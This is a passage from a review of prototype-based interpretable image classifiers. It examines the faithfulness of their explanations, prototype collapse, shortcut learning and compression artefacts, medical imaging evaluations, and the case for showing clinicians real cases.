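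The repair has two parts, masking and an alignment loss. Masking hides or scrambles random rectangles in the training images. For the alignment loss, each image goes through the network again with everything outside the highlighted region blanked out, and the loss penalises any difference in the map of scores. The table compares each original network with its best repaired version. TesNet and ProtoPool are later networks related to ProtoPNet, and the best repaired version of TesNet used masking alone.

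| Network | Box moved (%) | Fall in score (%) | Prototypes overtaking | Accuracy before and after alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4, 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5, 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6, 75.8 |
| TesNet, repaired | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6, 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8, 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2, 77.4 |
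| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5, 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9, 78.0 |

"Box moved" is the share of the two boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them. "Prototypes overtaking" is the average number of extra prototypes from other classes that scored higher than the original one after the alteration.

The repair worked well for ProtoPNet and TesNet, partly for ProtoTree and hardly at all for ProtoPool. It did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Masking alone cut ProtoPNet's fall in score from 23.7% to 5.0% on birds, but made almost no difference on cars (28.4% before and 28.3% after). Adding the alignment loss reduced the fall on cars to 1.3%. That loss increases training time by about 40% because each image passes through the network twice.

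These alterations are a worst case, and an ordinary change of background would probably have less effect. The alignment loss also trains the network for something close to what the benchmark measures, so a good score doesn't prove the boxes are accurate in every respect. Sacha and colleagues did not test whether people understand the repaired explanations better.

### When the top prototypes do not settle the label

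Even with perfect boxes, a display can mislead by leaving out prototypes. In the penguin example, the network classified the image as a royal penguin by 115 points to 47, and a one-prototype display would show only the royal beak. Soria and colleagues imagine a second image in which the emperor beak and neck patch score 6 and 7 instead of 1 and 3, with the other scores unchanged. The royal beak is still the top prototype, with the same score, but emperor penguin now has the higher total, 137 to 115. The same explanation fits both images, so it can't be a sufficient reason for either label.

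An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the encoded image that guarantees the label, whatever the remaining scores are within the limits those facts impose. The simplest method for building one adds prototypes in order of their scores, starting with the highest. Each prototype left out must then score between zero and the lowest score on the list. The method stops when the predicted class would still win even if the omitted prototypes had the scores in that range that are worst for it.

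If the list shows only the royal beak, the other four scores could be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case, both emperor prototypes and the shared black back score 8, the royal crests score 0, and the emperor wins by 216 points to 120. The second-highest prototype, the emperor neck patch, is evidence for the wrong species, but adding its score of 3 to the list limits the remaining three scores to at most 3. The royal penguin then wins even in the worst case, by 95 points to 81, so two prototypes are enough to guarantee the decision.

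Soria and colleagues found that real networks needed much longer lists. They trained ProtoPNets on seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The average list had 8.8 prototypes for handwritten digits, 24.9 for cars, 41.4 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, 239.3 for birds and 896.6 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations, which show a fixed number of top prototypes, are misleading for these networks.

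That conclusion depends on a demanding standard, because the worst case may combine scores that no photograph could produce, such as a perfect emperor neck and a perfect royal beak on the same bird. A shorter list might therefore be enough for every real image. A display of the top ten prototypes can also be useful without being a proof, as long as users know it is incomplete. Showing each class's total score and how much of it the displayed prototypes contributed would help.

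The second method uses the distances between prototypes to rule out some impossible combinations. If a patch is 0.2 from the royal beak, and the royal beak is 3 from the emperor beak, then the patch must be between 2.8 and 3.2 from the emperor beak. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the average explanation from 41.4 items to 8.7. For correctly classified birds it still needed 671 patch-prototype pairs, and for misclassified birds it needed all 98,000. Soria and colleagues suggest that a very long explanation could serve as a warning that the model is uncertain. The formal repair provides a guarantee, but for detailed classes the explanation is too long to read.

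### Noise and compression

A faithful display can still mislead if the similarity the network computes between two patches differs from the one the viewer sees. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's explanations require patches the network scores as similar to look similar to people, and vice versa. They tested both directions on images of birds.

The noise experiment changed each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. The changes were meant to move a prototype's best match without changing the predicted species. In one example, the network first matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. After the change, it matched the same prototype to the bird's belly, with a higher score.

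They then tried this on 200 correctly classified images for each of two networks, and counted a success if they could move the match for at least one of the five highest-scoring prototypes. They succeeded on 99.5% of images with one encoder and 93.0% with the other. These figures show that a high similarity score does not guarantee a resemblance that a person could see. They do not estimate how often ordinary explanations fail, because such noise would not occur by accident.

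The compression experiment is closer to everyday use, because a dataset's classes could differ in compression by accident if they came from different sources. Hoffmann and colleagues chose half of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed their training photographs as JPEG files, which leaves faint artefacts. They compared the network's scores for compressed and original versions of the same test photographs. Without the artefacts, the scores of the top prototypes dropped sharply, and other prototypes often replaced them.

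Accuracy fell too, from 80.2% to 44.8% for one of the three networks. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss came from the species with compressed training images. If the two halves had about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on those species fell by about 71 points. The network had learned to recognise compression as well as birds, but its explanations showed pairs of similar-looking heads and wings. A hospital could have the same problem if most of its malignant scans came from one machine, and doctors might find it harder to spot than a mismatched bird.

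Both repairs helped only partly. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut the success rate of the noise from 99.5% to 34.0% for one network and from 93.0% to 27.0% for the other. It also cut accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, which few users would accept. The repair for the compression problem was to compress each training image, whatever the species, with a probability of one half. Accuracy on the original photographs was then between 76.3% and 77.7%, and the scores became much more stable, though not completely. This remedy is practical, but the developer has to know which artefact to look for.

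Less subtle changes to a photograph can also lead ProtoPNet to match it with prototypes from the wrong species. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of ProtoPNet's three closest prototypes came from other species. When they rotated the photograph by 25 degrees, one of the closest was a piece of background from a photograph of another species. Training with more varied crops did not help. ProtoTree followed the same path through its tree after both changes.

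### What people make of learned prototypes

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also ran a study with 15 people, using prototypes from ten everyday classes such as snowmobiles. Participants first saw a set of prototypes and guessed the class. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% with ProtoTree's. Much of that difference comes from the models' designs, because ProtoTree shares prototypes between classes, and those near the top of the tree may have little to do with the final label.

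Participants then saw each prototype with its class and judged whether it was useful for identifying that class. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as fully useful. This makes the 98% less impressive, since one picture of a whole snowmobile is enough to choose correctly from ten very different classes. The study was small. It measured whether prototypes are recognisable, but neither task tested whether a prototype resembled the patch that the network matched to it, so it provides little evidence about the similarity gap.

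In *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) tried to improve on studies like this with a larger set of experiments. They argue that earlier work had serious flaws in its experimental design and in how it presented tasks to participants. They used three measures of interpretability, each with its own experiment, and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One experiment concerned the interpretability of the decision process itself. The snowmobile task does not separate this from whether people recognise the prototypes, though a person may recognise every prototype and still be unable to follow how the network reached its answer.

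Soria and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people can interpret prototype-based models. But a person who understands an explanation cannot tell from it whether the network would give the same label to another image with the same top prototypes.

### Both tests applied to retrieved cases

A retrieved case is a real image, and showing it whole avoids the problem of misplaced boxes, but it may have played no part in the decision. One way to check is to delete the case from the database and run the query again. Deleting it can change the label if the neighbours vote on it, but changes only the example shown if a separate network chooses the label, as in a twin system.

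The case may still have influenced the network during training, but closeness is a poor guide to how much. With the six lesion scans, the classifier that used class averages narrowly labelled the query malignant. We can test each scan's influence by leaving it out and recomputing the averages, with the encoder fixed. Without M1, the nearest scan, the malignant average moves to (7, 2.5), which is 3.64 from the query, and the label changes to benign. Leaving out B1, only the fifth nearest, also changes the label to benign, because the benign average moves to within 2.12 of the query. Leaving out B2 or B3 does not change the label, yet a display of the three nearest scans would include both and omit B1.

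In a real network each scan also affects the encoder, so a full test would require retraining the network without that scan. Comparing loss gradients, as Hanawa and colleagues did, comes closer to measuring this influence than comparing features does. Wolf and colleagues point out that even when the neighbours vote, they show which cases contributed to the prediction but not how the network transformed the image.

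Retrieval can have a similarity gap too, because it relies on the same kind of latent distance. An encoder that had learned to recognise compression could return scans from the same source instead of scans with the same disease. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test retrieval, but a developer could apply their method by changing a scan's compression slightly, searching again and checking whether the same cases come back. Seeing the whole image might help a doctor notice a poor match, but not if a scan retrieved for its source happened to show a similar lesion. Some retrieval systems mark the matching patches, which makes the intended comparison clearer. However, those marks also come from cells of the encoder's grid, so they could be misplaced, as ProtoPNet's boxes can.

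## How prototype quality depends on training

A prototype network usually learns its prototypes along with the rest of the network, so their usefulness depends on how well training went. Training counts as successful here if the classifier labels new images correctly, similar images lie close together in latent space, the prototypes of a class differ from one another, and the decoder, if there is one, turns latent points into accurate images. Developers nearly always measure accuracy because it takes only a set of labelled test images. The other three conditions take more work to check, and an accurate network can fail any of them.

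Carretero and colleagues measured collapse in OPAL, whose prototypes are fixed axes of the latent space. They counted how many different places in an image the prototypes of the correct class respond to. If m prototypes have their highest values in u different cells of the grid, the collapse score is:

1 − (u − 1) / (m − 1)

The score is 0 when five prototypes peak in five different cells, 0.5 when they peak in three, and 1 when they all peak in the same cell. OPAL averaged 0.02 on birds and 0.05 on dogs. Without the competition between prototypes, those scores rose to 0.77 and 0.94, so in a typical dog photograph the five prototypes marked only one or two places. Accuracy on dogs was slightly higher without the competition, so selecting a model by accuracy alone would have favored the version with collapsed prototypes.

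The score counts two neighbouring cells on the same wing as different places, and it gives a cell of background as much weight as a beak. Carretero and colleagues therefore used two further measures on the bird photographs, in which people have annotated the body parts. Consistency measures how reliably a prototype lands on the same body part in different photographs, and stability measures how reliably it stays there when noise is added. Removing both the competition and the rule that keeps only each prototype's highest value lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 85.0%, but it lowered consistency from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

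### Why prototypes collapse

One possible cause of prototype collapse is the classification loss. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects prototype collapse to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training, when a network already labels nearly all its training images correctly. The cross-entropy loss can still fall if the network's representations of the images in each class move closer to the class average. If every patch of every sparrow photograph ended up at the same point, that point would also be the best place for all ten sparrow prototypes.

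Jia and colleagues call this outcome a geometric inevitability. That seems too strong, because the argument describes a limit that real training may never reach, and OPAL hardly collapses even though it trains with cross-entropy alone. But the argument explains why the collapse doesn't show up in accuracy, because training that makes a class easy to recognise also removes the differences within it that several prototypes would need to represent.

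Prototypes that reach the same point also tend to stay together. *DDCL* (2026), a paper on clustering without labels, proves for one common loss that two prototypes at the same point receive updates in the same direction, so nothing pulls them apart. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) makes a similar point about self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on images without labels. In its experiments, updating the encoder and the prototypes together made the prototypes redundant early in training, while updating them separately kept them more varied. Neither paper studies labelled classification, but the argument about updates should carry over to the classification loss when two prototypes of a class have the same position and weights.

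### Duplicates and black background in mammograms

Prototypes can have problems other than collapse. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues propose measures that compare prototypes with radiologists' markings on the images. They applied these measures to three networks trained on 2,458 mammograms from a public collection, in which experts had outlined each abnormality and described its type.

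Relevance, purity, uniqueness and coverage are based on the ten training patches that activated each prototype most. A prototype is relevant if at least one of its ten patches contains the centre of an abnormality. Its purity is the share of those patches that show the most common type of abnormality among them. Uniqueness is the number of different types found divided by the number of relevant prototypes, and coverage is the number of different types found divided by the 132 types in the collection. The table also gives AUC, the probability that the network scores a random malignant image higher than a random benign one.

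| Measure | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (%) | 77 | 79 | 75 |
| Prototypes in the model | 400 | 400 | 90 |
| Share that are relevant | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Purity (mass or calcification) | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Uniqueness | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Coverage | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Highest weight to the right class | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

About two thirds of the prototypes showed no abnormality in any of their ten patches, even though one abnormal patch would have been enough to count. Some showed normal tissue or the black area around the breast, and ProtoPNet had several duplicate prototypes of the pectoral muscle. These prototypes still had non-zero weights, so they could affect the diagnosis. Judged by classification alone, all three networks would look like reasonable substitutes for an ordinary classifier with the same type of encoder, which reached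 an AUC of 80%.

No network was best overall. BRAIxProtoPNet++ had the highest AUC and covered the most types of abnormality, but its prototypes had the lowest purity for distinguishing masses from calcifications. PIP-Net had the lowest AUC and the highest uniqueness, partly because it had so few prototypes. In one run of PIP-Net, 16 of 48 prototypes were relevant and covered ten types of abnormality. In one run of BRAIxProtoPNet++, 135 of 400 were relevant and covered 33 types, so the model was more complete but had lower uniqueness.

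The results also suggest that BRAIxProtoPNet++'s rule of one prototype per training image helps only a little, because images from different patients can contain nearly the same patch. In one test case that Pathak and colleagues examined, most of the active prototypes pointed to the same region next to the lesion.

The prototypes also located lesions poorly. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for a perfect match. The most active prototype in each image had an average IoU between 0.04 and 0.07. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), from Eindhoven University of Technology, reports a higher average of 0.25 between its prototypes and boxes that physicians drew on mammograms and images of colorectal polyps. Two boxes of equal size have that IoU when they share 40% of their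 area. The paper concludes that the prototypes correspond visually to clinically relevant regions, but the standard deviation was 0.29, larger than the average, so many prototypes must have missed the lesion almost entirely.

### Keeping prototypes apart

The simplest remedy is a warm-up, a period in which only part of the network trains. Carretero and colleagues describe the problem it addresses as a moving target, because the prototypes have to settle in a latent space that the encoder is still changing. Some networks train the classifier first and add the prototypes once the encoder is reasonably stable. Pathak and colleagues did the reverse with ProtoPNet, training the prototypes for five epochs before updating the encoder. The findings on separate updates in *Why Prototypes Collapse* support the general idea, though they don't show which order is better.

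Extra loss terms can also push prototypes apart. ProtoPNet's separation cost acts only between classes, while a diversity term acts within a class by penalising similar prototypes. Jia and colleagues argue that the classification loss can outweigh such a penalty, so their model, AMP, replaces it with a hard constraint that keeps the prototypes of each class at length one and at right angles to each other.

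Prototypes at right angles to each other can still match the same patch. AMP scores a patch against a prototype by squaring the patch's length along the prototype's direction. With prototypes along (1, 0) and (0, 1), a patch at (3, 4) scores 9 against the first and 16 against the second. If every other patch in the image is close to (0, 0), it is the best match for both prototypes. AMP therefore adds a penalty when two prototypes of a class respond to the same places, and another that concentrates each response in a small area. It also starts with ten prototypes per class and reduces the weights of unhelpful ones to exactly zero. Most bird images then activate three prototypes.

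On birds, adding the right-angle rule raised AMP's accuracy from 85.2% to 88.4% and its consistency, a measure of prototype quality, from 65.0 to 76.8. Consistency doesn't measure collapse well, because ten copies of a good head detector would all pick out the head every time and so score highly.

*Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) gives each of a class's ten prototypes its own attention head. Attention heads are parallel computations that combine information from across the image in different ways, and each prototype uses only its own head's output. An additional loss makes the prototypes more distinct, and it worked best at a moderate weight.

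Their second remedy, for background prototypes, requires a mask showing where the bird is and penalises a prototype when too much of its response falls outside the mask. With a threshold of 0.3, a prototype with 45% of its response on the background gets a penalty of 0.15, and one with 25% gets none. Lin and Wright found that thresholds of 0.20 to 0.25 gave the best accuracy, while thresholds below 0.10 did harm, probably because cells at the bird's edge always include some background.

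Using fewer prototypes may also help. When Carretero and colleagues raised the number per class from five to ten, a few of the extra prototypes ended up on uninformative areas or the background. They suggest that a class has a limited number of distinctive regions.

### HierViT, with and without its prototypes

Most of these remedies come from work on bird images. *Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Gallée, Beer and Götz, 2025) describes HierViT, a successor to Proto-Caps and one of the more thoroughly tested medical designs. HierViT replaces the capsule network with a vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares and repeatedly mixes information between them. A separate branch then produces a vector for each visual attribute, such as roundness or spiculation, and the network computes the diagnosis from all of these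 vectors.

As in the main Proto-Caps experiments, each score of each attribute has 16 prototypes, and the network uses display-only projection. Training begins with a warm-up on the diagnosis, the attributes and, where available, the lesion outline. It adds the prototype loss after two epochs for lung nodules and after 20 for skin lesions.

The standard version computes malignancy from the patient's own attribute vectors and finds the nearest prototypes only for display. Gallée and colleagues also tested a version that, like Proto-Caps, determines malignancy from the nearest prototypes and takes the attribute scores from the ratings of the displayed images. The table gives the percentage of lung nodule predictions within one point of the radiologists' rating, with standard deviations over five splits for malignancy.

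| Version | Malignancy | Roundness | Margin | Lobulation | Spiculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8 (1.4) | 97.4 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 90.8 |
| Prototypes make the prediction | 94.4 (1.9) | 92.2 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 86.0 |
| No prototype learning | 95.0 (2.0) | 97.3 | 91.5 | 94.3 | 91.3 |
| No attribute learning | 93.7 (2.5) | – | – | – | – |
| No outline learning | 95.6 (1.2) | 97.6 | 92.5 | 94.5 | 91.3 |

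Malignancy accuracy hardly depends on the prototypes. The first three versions differ by at most 0.6 points, well within the variation between splits. Dropping the outlines raises accuracy by 0.8 points, which Gallée and colleagues treat as a real difference because the confidence intervals don't overlap. But those intervals are too narrow, since they were calculated as if all 27,379 samples were independent, when many are annotations of the same nodule by different radiologists.

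Attribute scores are worse when the prototypes make the prediction. The error rate for lobulation (a lobed outline) roughly doubles, from 5.7% to 11.3%, so in about one case in nine, the nodule on screen has a lobulation rating more than a point away from the patient's. Making the display faithful in this way also lowers malignancy accuracy by 0.4 points, a much smaller loss. The standard version has better attribute scores, but the pictures it shows did not contribute to the diagnosis.

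Gallée and colleagues then examined the prototypes in three ways. The first, which they call truthfulness, is how often the rating of the displayed image agrees with the score the network predicted. For lung nodules it was between 95.5% and 100%, depending on the attribute. For skin lesions it was at least 96.0% for six of the seven attributes and 69.4% for regression structures, which are areas where a lesion has faded or scarred. High agreement isn't evidence that the displayed image influenced the diagnosis.

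The second test measured diversity by counting how many prototypes were the nearest one to at least one test image. On average, HierViT used only 3.8 of the 16 prototypes for each attribute score on lung nodules, and 7.6 on skin lesions. Proto-Caps used 7.8 on lung nodules. Gallée and colleagues point to a difference in the loss, which pulls only the nearest prototype towards each training image in Proto-Caps but all 16 prototypes of the correct score in HierViT.

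In the example of the six lesion scans, suppose the malignant class has two prototypes and the loss pulls both toward every malignant scan. The point with the smallest total distance to M1, M2 and M3 is M2 itself, at 4.11, so both prototypes move toward M2. If the loss pulled only the nearest prototype toward each scan, one could settle on M1 and the other between M2 and M3, which lowers the total to 1.41. With the encodings fixed, HierViT's prototype loss is therefore lowest when all the prototypes of a score have collapsed to a single point. The HierViT paper acknowledges that this loss doesn't account for diversity, and says the design was motivated by better accuracy when the prototypes make the prediction.

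The third test, of counterfactuals, replaced each attribute vector with the farthest prototype instead of the nearest, which should make the attribute score wrong. It did so 99.7% of the time for calcification, 97.2% for roundness, 56.7% for spiculation and only 34.5% for lobulation, so the most distant lobulation prototype still gave the right score in about two thirds of cases. The latent space evidently does not separate strongly lobed nodules from smooth ones very well, although the standard version scores 94.3% on lobulation.

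Gallée and colleagues also tried four weights for the prototype loss, from 0.001 to 1. A weight of 0.01 gave the best result for most outputs, so they used it throughout. A weight that small keeps training focused on the diagnosis, and may also limit how far the loss can pull the prototypes together.

A doctor can correct HierViT's attribute scores and see how the diagnosis changes. The network replaces the corrected attribute's vector with the prototype most often chosen for the right score. Correcting every wrong attribute using the radiologists' ratings raised malignancy accuracy to 95.6%, and the first three corrections produced almost all of the gain. That is an upper limit, since a real user would not notice every mistake. Calcification errors mattered most. When the network got calcification wrong, it got malignancy right for only 52.6% of nodules.

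### Whether quality rises with accuracy

Lin and Wright propose two measures that make the comparison easier on birds. They assign a prototype to a body part if its response covers more than 20% of that part. Coverage combines the share of prototypes with at least one part (precision) and the share of parts with at least one prototype (recall):

Coverage = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

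If eight of ten prototypes each match an annotated part, and together they match six of the 15 parts, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4 and coverage is 0.53. Diversity is one minus the average of redundancy and imbalance. Redundancy is the overlap between prototypes on the same part, and imbalance is how unevenly the prototypes are spread over the parts.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Coverage | Diversity |
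|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1 | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.4 | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet | 76.7 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| Lin and Wright's network | 81.6 | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| The same, with the background penalty | 81.7 | 0.596 | 0.427 |

The three older networks are within 2.3 points of each other in accuracy, but PixPNet has less than half of ProtoPShare's coverage and more than twice its diversity. The background penalty raised diversity by 0.15 and accuracy by only 0.1 points. Coverage also favors prototypes that respond to large areas, because it measures how much of a part the response covers. A prototype that responds to half the bird qualifies for several parts, while a precise one on the tip of a wing may not qualify for any. This bias could explain some of PixPNet's low coverage, since PixPNet locates its prototypes at the level of pixels.

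Other comparisons are more favourable. Carretero and colleagues report accuracy, consistency and stability for seven networks on birds. Ranking the networks by each measure gives a correlation of 0.54 between accuracy and consistency and 0.36 between accuracy and stability, where 1 would mean the same order. In Jia and colleagues' comparison of seven partly different networks, the correlations are 0.79 and 0.46. With only seven networks in each comparison, the weaker correlations could be due to chance. The scores also depend heavily on the set-up, since ProtoPNet's consistency is 28.3 in one paper and 56.0 in the other.

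Accuracy and prototype quality probably rise together while a network is still poor, since an encoder that confuses the classes can't supply good prototypes for them. Among networks that classify well, accuracy is a weak guide to prototype quality. LucidPPN had the highest consistency in Carretero and colleagues' list, 71.2, with an accuracy of 81.5%, while ProtoPool was four points more accurate and had half the consistency. Carretero and colleagues point out that LucidPPN's lead may come from its use of a separate model that finds object parts during training. Such help improves prototypes but doesn't necessarily improve classification accuracy.

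### Rare findings and shortcuts

Medical datasets make several of these problems worse. The skin-lesion collection has only 1,011 cases, and Gallée and colleagues attribute the poor agreement for regression structures to its class imbalance. Among the lung nodules, 98.9% of the samples have the same score for internal structure. HierViT's 99.8% accuracy on that attribute is therefore not very informative, and replacing the nearest prototype with the farthest changed the answer in only 0.2% of cases. The other three scores have 48 prototypes in total but only about 300 samples, many of which show the same nodules, so a user may repeatedly see the same few patients for a rare finding.

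HierViT lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when most attribute labels were missing. With attribute labels for just 10% of the lung training samples, its malignancy accuracy was 92.9% and its average attribute accuracy was 92.7%, compared with 94.8% and 95.0% when all samples were labeled. In a related experiment that used a diffusion model to generate synthetic nodules, 20 fully annotated real cases were enough to reach 92.7% malignancy accuracy. These accuracy results don't show whether the prototypes were still varied.

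Shortcuts are harder to detect because training can appear to have succeeded. *Explainable prototype-based image classification using adaptive feature extractors in medical images* (Vasconcellos, Tavora and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The images with and without the disease often came from different sources, and the classifiers learned to distinguish the sources. Such a network would be accurate on test images from the same sources, its classes would form neat clusters, and its prototypes could be distinct. More training on the same data would not fix the problem.

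### What a failure looks like on screen

These problems also affect explanations that use real images, even though real images never blur. Suppose that training leaves the malignant prototype from the six-scan example at (20, 10), far from every scan. A decoder has not been trained on that region and would probably produce a poor picture. Display-only projection would show the nearest scan, M3, which is sharp but 14.3 from the prototype. By comparison, the two most distant scans in the set are only 8.1 apart. Replacing projection would move the prototype to M3, so the picture would match the vector, but the most extreme member of the class would then represent it.

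Retrieval depends on the same encoder, although it has no learned prototypes that could drift or collapse. Vasconcellos and colleagues explain that training for classification gathers each class around a single point, while a useful set of whole-image prototypes needs several separate clusters per class. If training has removed the difference between smooth and spiky malignant nodules, the search will still return a malignant nodule, but whether it is smooth or spiky will be close to chance. Their remedy is to train the encoder to move each image towards the nearest prototype of its own class, rather than towards one centre, and away from the nearest prototype of another class. They report up to 95.01% accuracy with only 43 prototypes.

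The table compares how each kind of example would probably look after different failures. Much of the table is inference, because none of the experiments described so far applies all three displays to the same badly trained network.

| What went wrong | Decoded prototype | Projected real image | Retrieved case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prototype is far from all training images | Blurred or unrecognisable | Sharp, but a poor match for the prototype | Unaffected |
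| Prototypes have collapsed | Near-identical pictures | The same image or close lookalikes | Unaffected |
| The encoder has lost the variation within a class | One generic picture | Sharp, but almost any member of the class | Right class, nearly arbitrary case |
| The encoder relies on a shortcut | Often normal | Normal | Normal, perhaps from the same scanner |
| The decoder is weak | Blurred | Unaffected | Unaffected |

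The best evidence for the first column comes from the early decoder networks. In Li and colleagues' network, the decoded car prototypes stopped looking like cars when nothing tied them to real images. ProtoVAE's digits and accuracy both got worse without its KL term. But decoded images don't always reveal a problem. A diffusion model can draw a sharp picture from almost any vector, and a decoder that smooths away fine detail would also remove the faint compression marks that a classifier had learned to use. Blur doesn't always indicate a problem either, as the last row shows.

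Real images sometimes reveal a failure. Someone without medical training can see that a black patch from the edge of a mammogram is irrelevant to cancer. Gallée and colleagues present two misclassified nodules for which some of the prototypes and their ratings clearly differ from the patient's scan, and they hope such mismatches would make a doctor suspicious. A patch of normal tissue is harder to catch because it looks like plausible evidence, and only an expert could tell that it shows nothing relevant. Displaying the distance between the prototype and its picture, next to a typical distance between training images, would expose a prototype like the one at (20, 10), but not a shortcut, since images from the same scanner are close together in that latent space.

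## The argument that clinicians should be shown real cases

A sharp real image can hide a badly trained prototype, but some researchers still think that clinicians should see real cases rather than synthetic ones. The argument has three premises:

1. Clinicians diagnose partly by comparing a patient with past cases.
2. A real case has a confirmed diagnosis and a medical record that a doctor can check. A synthetic image has neither.
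3. A synthetic image may show misleading anatomy.

If these premises are true, a real case is easier to verify than a synthetic image, so a system that explains diagnoses should show real cases when it can.

Bektaş and Gönen (2025) come closest to making the whole argument in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, a position paper mostly about predicting how long patients will survive. In one example, a model predicts an intermediate risk because the patient resembles one earlier patient with short survival and another with moderate survival. They think this kind of explanation suits clinicians, who often recall prototypical cases. They prefer prototypes that correspond to real patients because the system can then display an actual medical record, but they also accept synthetic prototypes that remain interpretable, for example with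 laboratory values in a plausible range. They report no experiment comparing the two.

The paper that introduced Proto-Caps, *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information*, gives a narrower reason for using real samples. Earlier networks for lung nodules also predicted attributes such as spiculation, but doctors had no way to check those scores. Proto-Caps shows them a real nodule that radiologists have already scored, so they can check the predicted scores against the radiologists' scores. A decoded nodule could look just as real, but no radiologist would have scored it. The paper doesn't compare real samples with synthetic ones.

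In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) review more than 100 studies of AI for microscope slides of tissue. They write that examples mirror how pathologists compare an ambiguous case with familiar reference cases, which is the first premise. They also note that realistic altered tissue is hard to generate without violating biological constraints, which supports the third premise. But they warn that example-based methods depend on the quality of the latent space, and that poorly defined examples can mislead.

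### Do people think in cases or in averages?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how people recognise the members of a category. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, describe the two main theories. According to prototype theory, people summarise each category by its central tendency and assign a new item to the category whose centre it most resembles. The centre may be an actual member or, in looser versions, a point that matches no member. According to exemplar theory, people remember individual members without summarising them, and the more a member resembles the new item, the more it influences the judgement.

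The six lesion scans show how much the two theories can differ. Suppose similarity falls with distance d as e^(−d), a common choice in exemplar models. Someone who compares the query with the two class averages gets a similarity of 0.080 for malignant and 0.074 for benign, so malignant has 52% of the total. Someone who remembers all six scans gets 0.70 for malignant and 0.25 for benign, so malignant has 74% of the total, and M1 alone accounts for two thirds of all the similarity.

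Exemplar theory explains some things that a simple average can't. Watermelons vary in size more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between the two typical sizes is more likely to be a watermelon. A person who remembered only the average sizes would not know this. People also learn exceptions, and exemplar models repeatedly fitted participants' answers in experiments better than prototype models.

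However, those experiments are a weak guide to medicine. More than 30 of them used the same small puzzle, in which each item has four features with two possible values each, so there are only 16 items. Participants learned five items from one category and four from another, then classified the other seven. In one experiment, only 36 of 96 people completed even one round without errors in 32 attempts. Critics of exemplar theory object that natural categories are very different, and doubt that people store every example they meet. Memorising nine awkward items probably has little in common with learning what pneumonia looks like from thousands of X-rays.

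Zubek and Kuncheva favour more flexible theories in which people remember both typical and atypical members of a category. They cite a brain-imaging study in which typical examples produced activity similar to that for other members of their category, but one brain region responded most consistently to the least typical examples. Other work suggests that people remember more or less detail depending on how complex the category is.

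This gives the first premise some support, but it doesn't show that real cases are better. If doctors rely on prototypes, an accurate picture of a class average might serve them just as well, even though it doesn't come from any one patient. If they rely on exemplars, real cases, including unusual ones, have the advantage. If they use both, the best display might show a typical case beside the nearest one. Both theories also describe what people remember, while an explanation shows doctors a case they have probably never seen.

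Doctors also learn explicit rules. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) chose the Proto-Caps network partly because its attributes follow the defined criteria that medical staff learn to use for diagnosis. They surveyed six radiologists who used the network, and several comments described the explanations as helpful reminders of the criteria for malignancy. For these radiologists, an example may have worked more as an illustration of a rule than as a precedent.

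### What a record can confirm

The second premise requires a confirmed diagnosis, but the malignancy labels in Proto-Caps are only radiologists' ratings. A doctor using it therefore sees a real nodule with other radiologists' opinions of it, but no biopsy result. The developers also left out nodules with an average rating of 3, the indeterminate score, so these never appear as examples, although a doctor with a borderline case might find them the most useful.

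Biopsies provide better labels, but a correctly labelled image isn't necessarily informative. *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues, 2025) used 200 digital breast tomosynthesis scans from 101 patients, all with biopsy results. Tomosynthesis combines several X-ray images into a three-dimensional view of the breast. One network searched slices of each scan for lesions, and a ProtoPNet then classified lesions as benign or cancerous.

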